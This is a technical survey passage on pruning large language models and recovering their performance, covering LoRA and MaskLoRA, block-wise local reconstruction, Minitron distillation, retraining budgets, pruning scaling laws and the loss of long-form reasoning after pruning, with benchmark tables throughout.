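Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of its input, and compares only weights that feed the same output. A weight of 0.1 on an input of size 100 scores 10, while a weight of 1 on an input of size 1 scores 1, so Wanda removes the larger weight. Up to a constant, the square of the score is Le Cun and colleagues' saliency, computed for one matrix's output error instead of the whole network's loss. On LLaMA-7B with half the weights removed, perplexity rose from 5.68 to 7.26 with Wanda, 7.22 with SparseGPT and 17.29 with magnitude pruning.

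Sun and colleagues also retrained the Wanda-pruned model. Pruning had lowered its zero-shot accuracy, the average score on seven sets of short questions answered without worked examples, from 59.99% to 54.21%. Three days of full fine-tuning on four GPUs raised it to 58.15%, recovering 68% of the lost accuracy.

### Training under one per cent of the weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) saves memory by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to each matrix, the product BA of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, B and A have 131,072 entries in total, 0.8% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. Adam keeps running averages only for the entries of B and A. With LoRA, Sun and colleagues reached 56.53% in 12 hours on one GPU, a recovered share of 40% in a twenty-fourth of the GPU time.

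LoRA's correction, BA, has no zeros, so adding it to a pruned matrix W makes the pruned weights nonzero again, while keeping it separate adds computation every time the model runs. Zimmer, Andoni and colleagues (2023) solved this in *PERP* with MaskLoRA, which applies the pruning mask M to the correction throughout training, so that the layer computes (W + M ⊙ BA)x. On OPT-13B with half its weights pruned, MaskLoRA gave 49.65% zero-shot accuracy, compared with 47.40% when they masked the correction only at the end and 50.88% for ordinary LoRA.

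They also tried training much smaller parts of a model. The table gives perplexities for OPT-2.7B after magnitude pruning and 1,000 training steps. The unpruned model scores 12.47.

| Part trained | Share of weights | 50% removed | 70% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 265.13 | 7,252.22 |
| Normalisation parameters | 0.013% | 17.24 | 58.08 |
| Biases | 0.034% | 16.56 | 37.24 |
| MaskLoRA | 0.882% | 15.75 | 25.58 |
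| Everything | 100% | 15.63 | 26.86 |

Biases shift a layer's signal, and normalisation parameters mostly rescale it. Retraining only these parameters undoes most of the damage at 50% sparsity, much as the pruned ResNet-50 needed little more than fresh statistics. In both cases, the limited repair falls behind when pruning is heavy. Even full retraining does not completely repair the language model at 50%, though. SparseGPT reached a perplexity of 13.48 on the same model without gradient training, well below the 15.63 reached by magnitude pruning and 1,000 steps of full retraining. At this model size, choosing which weights to remove and adjusting the rest well helped more than the retraining did.

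LoRA saves more memory than time. On OPT-2.7B, the faster version of MaskLoRA processed 4,700 tokens a second, compared with 3,500 for full retraining. The speedup is limited because each step still has to pass through the whole model, which also means the GPU has to store intermediate values from almost every layer.

### Local reconstruction

Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025), in *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, avoid this by training one piece of the model at a time. A language model is a stack of blocks, each with an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. A piece can be a single matrix, half a block, a block or several blocks. Each one learns to reproduce the outputs of the original piece:

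minimise ‖f(X; θ) − f(X̂; M ⊙ θ̂)‖²

Here f is the piece, θ its original weights and θ̂ the weights in training. X is the input the piece receives in the original model, and X̂ the input it receives from the pruned and already repaired pieces before it. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Prune the model with a rule such as Wanda, and fix the mask.
2. Run the calibration text through the original model and store the outputs of the first piece as targets.
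3. Train the surviving weights of the pruned first piece to match those targets, for between one and ten passes through the text. The learning rate warms up over the first tenth of the steps and then falls linearly.
4. Freeze the repaired piece and run the text through it to get the inputs for the next one.
5. Repeat to the end of the stack.

Only the current piece and its optimiser state have to be on the GPU. A model with 32 billion weights can therefore be repaired on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, whereas MaskLoRA would need 275 gigabytes unless it recomputed intermediate values to save memory.

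Wagner and colleagues tested models from the OPT, LLaMA and Qwen families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. They mostly removed 50% or 60% of the weights, or used the 2:4 pattern, which removes two of every four neighbouring weights and which some GPUs can use to run the model faster. The next table compares repair in one-block pieces with MaskLoRA. Each passage has up to 4,096 tokens.

| Model and repair | Passages | Perplexity | Zero-shot accuracy | Time |
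|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, 50% removed, no repair | – | 9.14 | 56.61% | 3 minutes |
| Local reconstruction | 2,048 | 7.68 | 58.22% | 1.4 hours |
| MaskLoRA | 131,072 | 7.70 | 58.13% | 19 hours |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 2:4 pattern, no repair | – | 16.01 | 59.64% | 3 minutes |
| Local reconstruction | 2,048 | 8.93 | 64.16% | 1.5 hours |
| MaskLoRA | 131,072 | 8.89 | 64.02% | 196 hours |

Local reconstruction matches MaskLoRA with a sixty-fourth of the data. A likely reason is that each token gives it thousands of output values to match, while ordinary training gives only one correct next token. Neither method fully restores the original model's performance. The unpruned Qwen model scores 67.53%, and local reconstruction regained 57% of the accuracy lost to pruning. The unpruned LLaMA model has a perplexity of 5.83, and local reconstruction removed 44% of the increase caused by pruning.

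The comparison with full fine-tuning rests on less evidence, because Wagner and colleagues could run it only on OPT-1.3B. After they removed half the weights, full fine-tuning on about 131,000 passages gave a perplexity of 15.85, and local reconstruction in half-block pieces gave 15.60 with 1,024 passages. The unpruned model has a perplexity of 14.62.

This result may not hold for larger models. On a half-pruned LLaMA-2-7B, local reconstruction with 256 passages raised accuracy only from 56.03% to 56.14%, compared with 59.70% for the unpruned model. Sun and colleagues regained about two-thirds of the lost accuracy on the earlier LLaMA-7B with three days of full fine-tuning. The models and the amounts of data differ, but long full retraining may well recover accuracy that a short local repair cannot.

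### How large a piece to repair

Repairing one matrix at a time works poorly, although it is the natural choice because SparseGPT already solves that problem approximately. With the 2:4 pattern, LLaMA-2-13B had a perplexity of 7.71 before repair, 7.59 after matrix-by-matrix repair and 6.22 after block-by-block repair. For a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, the figures were 242.79, 58.58 and 12.85. Only at 72 billion weights did the difference between the two methods nearly disappear (5.96 and 5.86).

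Given the original model's inputs, each matrix reproduced its original output about equally well under every repair method. But when the whole repaired model ran, the small errors built up much more after matrix-by-matrix repair. Only matrices trained together can offset one another's errors, including errors that have passed through the nonlinear functions between them.

Wagner and colleagues tested whether a nonlinearity inside each piece matters by splitting each block of LLaMA-3-8B into three unusual groups that mixed attention and feed-forward matrices, each containing a nonlinear function. Perplexity was 12.1, compared with 19.2 for single matrices and 10.7 for half-blocks, so most of the improvement over single matrices comes from the nonlinearity. Increasing the data from 256 passages to 8,192 barely changed perplexity for single matrices (18.81 to 18.76) but lowered it from 12.16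 to 10.78 for half-blocks.

Beyond half a block, the size of the piece made little difference to perplexity, as these figures for the 2:4 pattern show.

| Model | No repair | Half a block | One block | Two blocks | Quarter of the model | Unpruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 21.85 | 10.24 | 10.31 | 10.32 | 10.53 | 5.83 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 8.00 | 6.06 | 5.97 | 6.01 | 6.13 | 4.90 |

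This is what the paper's title calls a free lunch. For the 32-billion-weight model, repairing half-block pieces takes 247 gigabytes less GPU memory than repairing 16-block pieces, but uses 20 gigabytes of ordinary memory to store the targets.

The choice of targets can matter more than Wagner and colleagues suggest in reporting no systematic effect. LLaMA-3-8B repaired in half-blocks reached 9.96 when each piece was repaired to match the original model's outputs. The result was worse, at 15.79, when the target was what the original piece would produce from the already damaged inputs, which leaves inherited errors uncorrected.

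### The pruning rule after repair

Wagner and colleagues found that the pruning rule mattered much less once they had repaired the models. They measured zero-shot accuracy on Qwen-2.5 models pruned with the 2:4 pattern and repaired block by block using 256 passages.

| Model size | Magnitude, before and after repair | Wanda, before and after | SparseGPT, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.28% → 39.25% | 36.76% → 43.08% | 38.53% → 42.85% |
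| 7 billion | 41.23% → 61.52% | 59.18% → 61.52% | 60.81% → 61.63% |
| 72 billion | 51.07% → 69.03% | 69.31% → 69.94% | 69.20% → 69.44% |

At 72 billion weights, repair shrinks the gap between magnitude pruning and Wanda from 18 points to less than one. In Saikumar and Varghese's MobileNet results, too, adjusting the surviving weights mattered more than choosing which ones to keep. The trend is uneven, since magnitude pruning still trailed SparseGPT by four points on LLaMA-2-7B after repair. It also does not hold when pruning is heavy. With 80% of LLaMA-3-8B's weights removed, block-by-block repair brought perplexity to 59.70 after Wanda and to more than 21,000 after magnitude pruning.

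The calibration text also affects which abilities the repair restores. Repairing the 32-billion-weight Qwen model on code instead of web text raised its score on a programming test from 26% to 55%, but lowered its zero-shot accuracy from 69.1% to 65.9%.

### A 97% reduction in perplexity

LoRA can also repair a model end to end in minutes, if the standard is modest. In *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models*, Nema, Kadiyala and Krishnamurthy (2026) combined pruning, recovery and quantisation (storing weights with fewer bits) in 120 configurations. Their recovery step trained rank-8 adapters, about 0.1% of the weights, for 200 steps on 256 passages of at most 128 tokens. The passages total under 33,000 tokens, whereas developers who prune more ambitiously may retrain on billions. Recovery reduced the perplexity of a Qwen-2.5-7B model with half its weights removed by magnitude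 from 920.6 to 24.3 in about two minutes.

Nema and colleagues describe this as a 97.4% reduction, but the repaired model still has about twice the perplexity of the unpruned model, which scores 11.8. The last column below divides each repaired model's perplexity by that of its unpruned original.

| Model | Removed | Pruned | Repaired | Unpruned | Reduction | Repaired ÷ unpruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
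| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50% | 920.6 | 24.3 | 11.8 | 97.4% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50% | 148.2 | 43.2 | 26.7 | 70.9% | 1.6 |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion weights) | 50% | 55.8 | 31.7 | 20.7 | 43.2% | 1.5 |
| Nemotron-Mini-4B | 30% | 50.1 | 22.0 | 18.5 | 56.0% | 1.2 |

The model with the largest reduction in perplexity ended up furthest from its original, because the reduction mostly reflects how badly pruning had damaged the model. The last column does not support Nema and colleagues' conclusion that recovery grows with model size. The recovered share is also misleading, because perplexity grows exponentially with the loss. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the share is 98.6% when measured on perplexity but 83% when measured on the loss.

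The same training had no measurable effect on unpruned models, which makes them a useful control. Nema and colleagues also compared distillation from the unpruned model with ordinary next-token training. On the full test set, the repaired Qwen-2.5-7B scored 28.80 with distillation and 27.48 without it. The other models were split fairly evenly between the two methods, so distillation seems unnecessary.

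Wagner and colleagues repaired the same Qwen model after removing half its weights by magnitude. Local reconstruction with 256 much longer passages raised its zero-shot accuracy from 46.87% to 64.50%, recovering 85% of the accuracy lost to pruning. Two minutes of LoRA is a good way to make a broken model usable, but local reconstruction looks like the better choice when an hour or so is available.

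### How much data is enough

How much data a repair needs depends on how much of the model was pruned. *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* measured this on three models that answer questions about images and have 3 to 7 billion weights each. The study removed either whole layers, or attention heads and neurons within layers, from the language part of each model. It then retrained the pruned models on 5%, 10%, 20% or all of the original instruction data, using both the correct answers and distillation from the original model's internal states.

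When pruning narrowed the layers by up to 45%, fine-tuning on 5% of the data gave over 90% of the performance achieved with all of it. For LLaVA, the largest of the three, that is about 33,000 of 665,000 examples. The study recommends using all the data once pruning removes more than half of the language part.

"Over 90%" is relative to the score after recovery with the full data, which falls as pruning increases. These are LLaVA's average scores after full-data recovery, as a percentage of the unpruned model's.

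| Removed from the language part | Before recovery | After recovery | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15%, whole layers | 72.2% | 98.1% | 93% |
| 30%, whole layers | 69.2% | 96.4% | 88% |
| 45%, within layers | 32.4% | 84.0% | 76% |
| 60%, within layers | 6.8% | 78.1% | 77% |

At 45% pruning, nine-tenths of the full-data result would be only about 76% of the original performance. The study's headline figure, that fine-tuning on 5% of the data retains over 95% of the original performance, can therefore apply only to lighter pruning.

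After light pruning, less of the model also needs to be retrained. At 15%, retraining only the projector was enough to keep all three models above 95% of their original performance. The projector is a small network that converts image features into inputs for the language part. Narrowing LLaVA's layers by 15% had lowered its score by 4.9 points on questions with images but only 1.4 points on the same questions with text alone, so most of the damage was to the link between the image and language parts. At 45%, text-only performance had also collapsed, and the language part needed training too.

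## Pruned language models retrained on billions of tokens, compared with training from scratch

Most of the repairs in the previous section used about half a billion tokens of text or less. Developers who cut a language model to half its size usually retrain it on tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which is enough to train a modest model from scratch. This again raises the question of whether a network of the same shape would do as well starting from random weights, which Liu and colleagues asked about image networks. *Small LLMs*, whose authors include two members of that team, examines the question for language models.

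### What the comparison holds equal

The study trained its own parent model so that the training data would be known, using the architecture of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and 200 billion tokens of filtered web text. It pruned this parent with six methods, then retrained each pruned model on 50 billion new tokens with ordinary next-token training. Two controls had the same shape as the pruned model, or the same pattern of zeros, but started from random weights. One control trained only on the 50 billion retraining tokens, so this comparison does not count the parent's training. The other trained on all 250 billion tokens used to train the parent and retrain the pruned model.

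Four of the methods are structured. Minitron-depth removes 16 of the 32 layers, and Minitron-width narrows every layer. FLAP removes attention heads and feed-forward channels whose inputs vary little, and Sheared LLaMA learns which parts to remove while training the weights. Wanda and SparseGPT remove individual weights, either anywhere in a matrix or in the 2:4 pattern. The study calls all of this 50% pruning, although the pruned models keep about 4.5 of the original 8.0 billion weights.

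The table shows perplexity on C4, a collection of web text, and average accuracy on eight zero-shot tests. The unpruned parent has a perplexity of 15.8 and an accuracy of 68.6%, where guessing would give about 34%.

| Method | Perplexity, pruned → retrained | Accuracy, pruned → retrained | From scratch, 50 billion | From scratch, 250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron-depth | 504.0 → 15.34 | 41.5% → 64.4% | 60.7% | 66.2% |
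| Minitron-width | 24,686.5 → 14.60 | 33.5% → 66.3% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| FLAP | 128.0 → 13.64 | 48.6% → 66.5% | 57.7% | 65.1% |
| Sheared LLaMA | 20.4 → 14.35 | 63.3% → 65.9% | 58.4% | 65.3% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 142.8 → 14.71 | 56.0% → 66.7% | 61.5% | 66.2% |
| Wanda, anywhere | 30.9 → 13.94 | 64.3% → 68.1% | 61.6% | 67.2% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 42.7 → 14.60 | 60.9% → 66.7% | 62.1% | 67.1% |
| SparseGPT, anywhere | 22.4 → 14.06 | 65.4% → 67.5% | 61.9% | 66.3% |

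### Judging a pruned model before recovery

Before retraining, the Minitron-width model was close to useless, with a perplexity of almost 24,700 and accuracy no better than chance. Its loss was 10.1, compared with 11.8 for guessing evenly among the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary. Retraining reduced the loss to 2.7, and the model finished in the middle of the group.

The collapse probably came from removing channels that all the layers share. For every token, each layer reads a shared list of numbers, or channels, and adds its own results to it. This parent has 4,096 of these channels, and Minitron-width deleted 1,024 of them from the whole model at once, along with over a third of the channels inside the feed-forward parts. *Small LLMs* suggests that choosing channels by the size of their activations can leave the shared signal "poorly conditioned", so later layers presumably received inputs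 unlike those in training. The same rule gave a perplexity of only 411 on Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B, so the collapse depended on the particular parent.

The weights that survived pruning were still valuable. A model of the same shape, trained from random weights on the same 50 billion tokens, ended 6.4 points lower than the pruned model. The pruned ResNet-50 was a milder case, since it needed little more than fresh statistics to recover.

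Accuracy before retraining was therefore a poor guide to accuracy afterwards. Among the structured methods, Sheared LLaMA started almost 30 points ahead of Minitron-width but finished slightly behind it. The recovered share is also misleading. It was 93% for Minitron-width and 66% for unstructured SparseGPT, although the SparseGPT model was more accurate both before and after retraining.

Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, found that rankings of pruned models can reverse after very little retraining. They pruned Nemotron-4 15B, an NVIDIA model, to about half its size. Only narrowing the layers initially did more damage than narrowing some and removing others, but gave a lower loss after about 0.8 billion tokens. Rankings among candidate shapes for the smaller model kept changing for the first 300 training steps,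 or somewhat over a billion tokens, and then settled. Some early differences lasted, however. A poor way of averaging the importance scores still gave a worse model after 1.8 billion tokens.

Briefly retraining each candidate shape before comparing losses is a safer way to choose a pruned model's dimensions than comparing losses right after pruning. *Small LLMs* skipped this step for several of its pruned models and chose the shape with the lowest loss before retraining, so better shapes may exist.

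### Whether the parent was worth training

Every pruning method beat the 50-billion-token control, by 3.7 to 8.8 points. The lead shrinks as both models train longer. Depth pruning's lead fell from 10.9 points at 10 billion tokens to 0.8 at 500 billion, and FLAP's fell from 16.4 points to 3.8.

Heavier pruning also reduced the lead for Minitron-depth, from 3.7 points at 50% to −0.2 at 81.3%, where only two layers remain. For Minitron-width, the lead was 6.4 points at 50%, 8.0 at 62.5%, 5.0 at 75% and 5.1 at 81.3%. *Small LLMs* presents the shrinking lead as a general finding, which the Minitron-width figures do not fit. A narrow model with all its layers seems to benefit much more from the original model's weights than a wide model with two layers.

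The 250-billion-token control was harder to beat. It outscored both Minitron models but scored below FLAP, Sheared LLaMA and three of the four sparse models. *Small LLMs* concludes that only fine-grained pruning passes on knowledge that extra tokens cannot replace, but its figures only weakly support this. FLAP removes whole heads and channels, yet it has the largest lead over the control (1.4 points) and the lowest perplexity of any model in the table. Most of the other gaps are small enough to be noise. The study trained each model only once, and its error estimates for the eight tests imply a standard error of about 0.6 points for the difference between two averages, if the errors are independent.

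The Minitron-width result looks doubtful for another reason. Its perplexity was 13.66 with 30 billion retraining tokens but worse, at about 14.6, with 50 billion, while the other structured models all improved with the extra tokens. If the 30-billion-token figure is right, width pruning can also beat the 250-billion-token control, which scored 14.37.

However, the structured models took more computation than controls trained on the same number of tokens. At a common estimate of six arithmetic operations per weight per token, training the 8-billion-weight parent took 9.6 × 10²¹ operations and retraining a structured model took another 1.35 × 10²¹, for a total of about 1.1 × 10²². The 250-billion-token control used 6.75 × 10²¹. With the same computation as the pruned model, it could have trained on about 400 billion tokens. At 500 billion tokens, the control for Sheared LLaMA reached 67.0%,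 compared with 65.9% for the pruned model, and the control for FLAP roughly matched its pruned model on accuracy but not on perplexity. So training a parent just to make one small model by structured pruning is probably not worthwhile. The sparse comparison is fairer, because zeroed weights saved no training time on the study's hardware.

Pruning compares better with training from scratch when a good parent model already exists. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, pruned with Minitron-width and retrained on 10 billion tokens, reached a perplexity of 14.40, about the same as a model trained from scratch on 250 billion tokens. This comparison leaves out the 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train the parent, but a developer who downloads the model does not have to repeat that training.

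### The Minitron recipe

*Small LLMs* borrowed Minitron's pruning rules but left out distillation, which is a central part of the original recipe. Muralidharan and colleagues designed the recipe to produce a family of models from one large one:

1. Pass 1,024 text samples through the parent and score its parts. The score of a channel, neuron or attention head reflects the size of its activations, averaged over the tokens in each sample and then combined across samples as a root sum of squares. A channel that averages 3 on one sample and 4 on another scores 5. The score of a layer is the rise in perplexity when the layer is missing, or one minus the cosine similarity between its input and output.
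2. List the shapes that fit the target size, usually fewer than 20. Retrain each candidate on about 1.8 billion tokens and keep the best.
3. Cut the lowest-scoring parts out of the weight matrices, which leaves a smaller dense model. Width pruning is preferable to depth pruning for models of up to 15 billion weights.
4. Retrain the result by distillation, with the unpruned model as the teacher.
5. To make a still smaller model, prune the one just produced.

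Distillation minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions, averaged over the tokens in the text:

loss = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) is the teacher's probability that the next token is v, and q(v) is the pruned model's. The loss is zero when p and q are identical. Matching only these final probabilities is enough unless pruning has removed many layers, in which case Muralidharan and colleagues recommend matching some internal states as well.

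The methods compared for making a 4-billion-weight model each used the same amount of computation, including running the teacher but not training it. HellaSwag tests everyday common sense, and MMLU tests academic and professional knowledge. Random guessing would score 25% on MMLU.

| Starting point and training | Tokens | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, ordinary training | 150 billion | 46.22% | 24.36% |
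| Pruned from 15 billion weights, ordinary training | 150 billion | 50.85% | 24.57% |
| Pruned from 15 billion weights, distillation | 100 billion | 51.04% | 37.81% |
| Pruned from 8 billion weights, distillation | 100 billion | 52.04% | 42.45% |

Nearly all the improvement on HellaSwag comes from pruning, while nearly all the improvement on MMLU comes from distillation. The eight tests in *Small LLMs* include HellaSwag but not MMLU, so adding distillation might have improved knowledge that those tests don't measure while barely changing the paper's averages. Nema and colleagues found no clear benefit from distillation, but they retrained for only 200 steps.

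The final row also favours pruning in two stages, although the intermediate 8-billion-weight model had to be retrained too. Each finished Minitron model was retrained on 94 billion tokens, about a fortieth of the 3.8 trillion used to train NVIDIA's earlier 8-billion-weight model. When training the largest model is included, Muralidharan and colleagues put the saving for a family of three models at a factor of 1.8.

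### Token budgets in released models

The original recipe assumes access to the parent model's training data, which most developers keep private. Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* that the parent is a less effective teacher on data it was not trained on. Fine-tuning it on about 100 billion tokens of the new data before distillation lowered the pruned model's validation loss by over 6%. The two steps can also run at the same time.

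Two half-size versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one pruned in width and the other in depth, were each retrained by distillation on 94 billion tokens. The parent scored 65.3% on MMLU, the width-pruned version 60.5% and the depth-pruned version 58.7%. The gap between the two pruned versions was much wider on school mathematics. The depth-pruned model ran 2.7 times as fast as the parent, and the width-pruned model 1.8 times as fast. According to *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), the depth-pruned model appears to be the only public model that combines such heavy layer removal with distillation on this scale.

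Sreenivas and colleagues describe the retraining budget as 150 times smaller than the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama-3.1-8B. *UniComp* (2026) adds the tokens used to fine-tune the teacher, for a total of 194 billion, which reduces the ratio to 77. Neither figure includes the parent model's own training.

Later releases have removed a smaller share of the parent and retrained for longer.

| Pruned model | Parent | Distillation tokens |
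|---|---|---|
| Minitron 8B | Nemotron-4 15B | 94 billion |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | 94 billion |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B | Mistral NeMo 12B | 380 billion |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | Nemotron Nano 12B v2 | about 480 billion |

The Mistral model scored 69.5% on MMLU, slightly above its parent's 69.0%. But the parent reached 70.1% after fine-tuning on the new data, so that data may explain the apparent gain. NVIDIA (2025) released the 9-billion-weight Nemotron model that August. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano 4B* describes how the company later pruned and distilled that model again to make a smaller one. Outside the company, *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) applies the recipe to a Polish language model.

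A model meant for one narrow task needs much less data, but it can lose its other abilities. Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, compressed a 32-billion-weight model that sorts financial headlines into 35 classes, using a dataset of about 2.6 billion tokens. The model was still useful at 16% of its original size, but its general knowledge collapsed well before it became that small. Distillation on the class labels alone worsened this loss, whereas also training on the teacher's written reasoning restored some of that knowledge. They also trained unpruned copies as a control and found that the training procedure itself reduced performance about twice as much as the compression did.

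### Predicting the loss after recovery

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *P² Law*, proposed a formula for choosing a token budget in advance. It adapts a well-known law for ordinary training, in which the loss falls as a power of model size and of the number of tokens:

L = L₀ + (1/ρ)^γ (1/N₀)^δ (N_C/N₀^α + D_C/D^β + E)

L is the loss after retraining and L₀ the loss before pruning. N₀ is the original number of weights, ρ the fraction removed and D the number of retraining tokens. The other symbols are constants fitted separately for each model family and pruning method.

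For Llama-3 models with whole layers removed, γ is −1.08, so the remaining gap L − L₀ grows as ρ^1.08. Suppose 16% of an 8-billion-weight model's weights are removed, and its loss after retraining is 0.10 above the original. With 33% removed and the same number of retraining tokens, the formula predicts a gap (0.33/0.16)^1.08 = 2.2 times as large, or about 0.22. Perplexity would then be 24% above the original, compared with 11% when 16% is removed.

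Retraining on more tokens narrows the gap slowly. In the same fit, β is 0.23, so doubling the tokens shrinks the token term by 15%, and halving that term takes about 20 times as many tokens. The other terms in the bracket do not shrink with more tokens, so part of the gap would remain however long the retraining lasted.

Chen and colleagues fitted the formula to six Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They removed 15% to 35% of the weights, or used the 2:4 pattern, and retrained on 0.5 or 1 billion tokens. The fit was close for layer removal, and constants fitted at lower pruning rates predicted the loss at higher rates well. It failed for a width-pruned Llama-3.1-8B, and constants fitted on small models usually predicted larger models' loss poorly. Chen and colleagues argue that the predicted curve still flattens at about the right point, which is what matters for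 choosing a budget.

The budgets in *Small LLMs* and the Minitron work are 10 to 500 times larger than any in these tests. With the constants for layer removal, the bracket is always positive, so the formula predicts that a pruned model can never outperform its parent. However, the Minitron-depth model in *Small LLMs* ended with a perplexity of 15.34, below the parent's 15.8. That parent had been trained on only 200 billion tokens and could still improve a lot by training on new text, so the law probably applies only to parents whose training was close to complete.

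*Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty, 2025) predicts task scores instead of loss. Its formula multiplies the original score by P₀(1 − r)^α, where r is the fraction of weights removed and P₀ and α are fitted constants. The formula has no term for retraining tokens, so it can't be used to choose how many to train on, but it can describe the effect of a fixed amount of recovery. Fine-tuning lowered α for language modelling from 0.73 to 0.47. If we ignore P₀, a model with half its weights removed would keep 72% of its original score instead of 60%.

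Sengupta and colleagues also report that pruning harms reasoning far less than question answering, with α values of 0.22 and 2.42 respectively. However, their reasoning tests are multiple-choice, and a model that guesses still gets between a quarter and a half of the answers right. Scores on such tests cannot fall far, so a small α may reflect the test format as much as any ability that survived.

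## Recovering reasoning and long answers in pruned language models

Many of the accuracy figures for language models in the last two sections come from multiple-choice tests. The model does not have to write anything in these tests, because the tester compares the probabilities it gives to a few fixed options and counts the most likely one as its answer. Pruned models recover much less of their ability to solve mathematics problems or write programs, which can take hundreds of tokens.

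*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* measured the difference in four instruction-following models with 2 to 8 billion weights. The study removed about a quarter of each model's layers, choosing those that changed their inputs least. It then had the unpruned model answer about 90,000 prompts and fine-tuned the pruned model on the answers. To fit the fine-tuning on one GPU, it used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in four bits each.

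The table gives each recovered model's score as a percentage of the original model's. GSM8K tests models on school mathematics word problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+ on writing short Python programs, and XSUM on summarising news articles.

| Model | Seven multiple-choice tests | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 86% | 26% | 39% | 30% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 76% | 63% | 39% | 75% |
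| Qwen-2.5-7B | 81% | 33% | 28% | 40% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B | 82% | 40% | 51% | 72% | 7% |

Guessing explains part of the gap, because random choices would score about 32% on the multiple-choice tests and close to zero on GSM8K. With the guessing score subtracted, Qwen keeps about 63% of its multiple-choice ability instead of 81%. That is still well above its average of 34% on mathematics and code, but on MMLU it keeps only 31% by this measure.

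Recovery training on roughly ten times as much data raised Qwen's GSM8K score from 33% to 54% of the original model's, but its MBPP+ and XSUM scores fell, and its average on the four writing tests barely changed.

Even fine-tuning on GSM8K's own training problems did not fully restore the pruned models' accuracy on its test problems. The study trained all the weights of three pruned models on about 54,000 solutions that the original models had written for the training problems. Qwen's test accuracy rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% before pruning, and Llama's rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3%. Qwen recovered 72% of its lost accuracy and Llama 65%, though these figures slightly overstate the recovery because they use the best score reached at any point in training. Mistral reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% before pruning, but more than half of its training solutions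 were wrong.

The study also tested the depth-pruned Minitron version of Llama-3.1-8B, which had already been distilled on 94 billion tokens. After further fine-tuning on self-generated answers, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K and 15.3% on MBPP+, which are 49.2% and 34.3% of the original model's scores. These results don't establish a limit on recovery, because the checkpoint had lost half its layers instead of a quarter, and Sreenivas and colleagues reported stronger results after additional training on mathematics, code and human preferences.

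Removing fewer layers preserves more of a model's performance but speeds it up less. With three of its 32 layers removed, Llama kept 80% of its average writing score and ran 1.13 times as fast. With eight removed, it kept 63% and ran 1.30 times as fast. However, heavier pruning can give better results after recovery. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026), a code model with 1.5 billion weights did better after fine-tuning with 10% or 15% pruned than with 5% pruned.

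### Why long answers suffer more

Errors build up over a long answer. Suppose a solution takes 200 tokens and a single wrong token ruins it. A model that predicts each token with 99.9% accuracy would get 82% of its solutions right, while one with 99% accuracy would get 13% right. On a question that needs only one decision, the two models would differ by less than one percentage point. Real models can correct some of their mistakes, so the example exaggerates the effect, but the same pattern appears in practice.

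He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, removed eight feed-forward layers from Mistral-7B without any recovery training. Its average on five multiple-choice tests fell from 69.3% to 64.3%, while its average on five writing tests fell from 22.3% to 0.8%. They trace part of the difference to the last step of the computation, in which the model turns a raw score for every token in its vocabulary into a probability. If pruning changes the raw scores by Δz, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities is roughly

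KL ≈ Var(Δz) / 2

where the variance gives more weight to tokens that were likely before pruning. Shifting every score equally changes nothing, but uneven shifts among the likeliest tokens can change which one the model writes. A multiple-choice test ignores most of these shifts because it compares only the listed options.

He and colleagues also found that, given the same prompt, the pruned and original models behaved similarly at the first generated token but diverged sharply after that, when the pruned model had to continue its own faulty text. Ordinary recovery training does not prepare it for this, because each prediction in training follows text written by a person or generated by the original model. One mistake can therefore leave the pruned model with a context that its recovery data never covered.

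Pruning also damages individual steps, which accumulating errors cannot explain. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* tested Qwen on arithmetic problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, whose answer is a single digit. When the model had to predict only that digit, its accuracy was 96% before pruning, 37% after pruning and 74% after recovery fine-tuning. When it wrote a free-form answer, the figures were 80%, 22% and 59%. Fine-tuning recovered about 63% of the lost accuracy in both cases. It recovered less on closing a bracket in a line of code, where accuracy fell from 85% to 40% and then rose to 49.5%. In another example, a pruned model correctly worked out that a farmer had 32 chickens laying six eggs a day each, then gave the total as 364 instead of 192.

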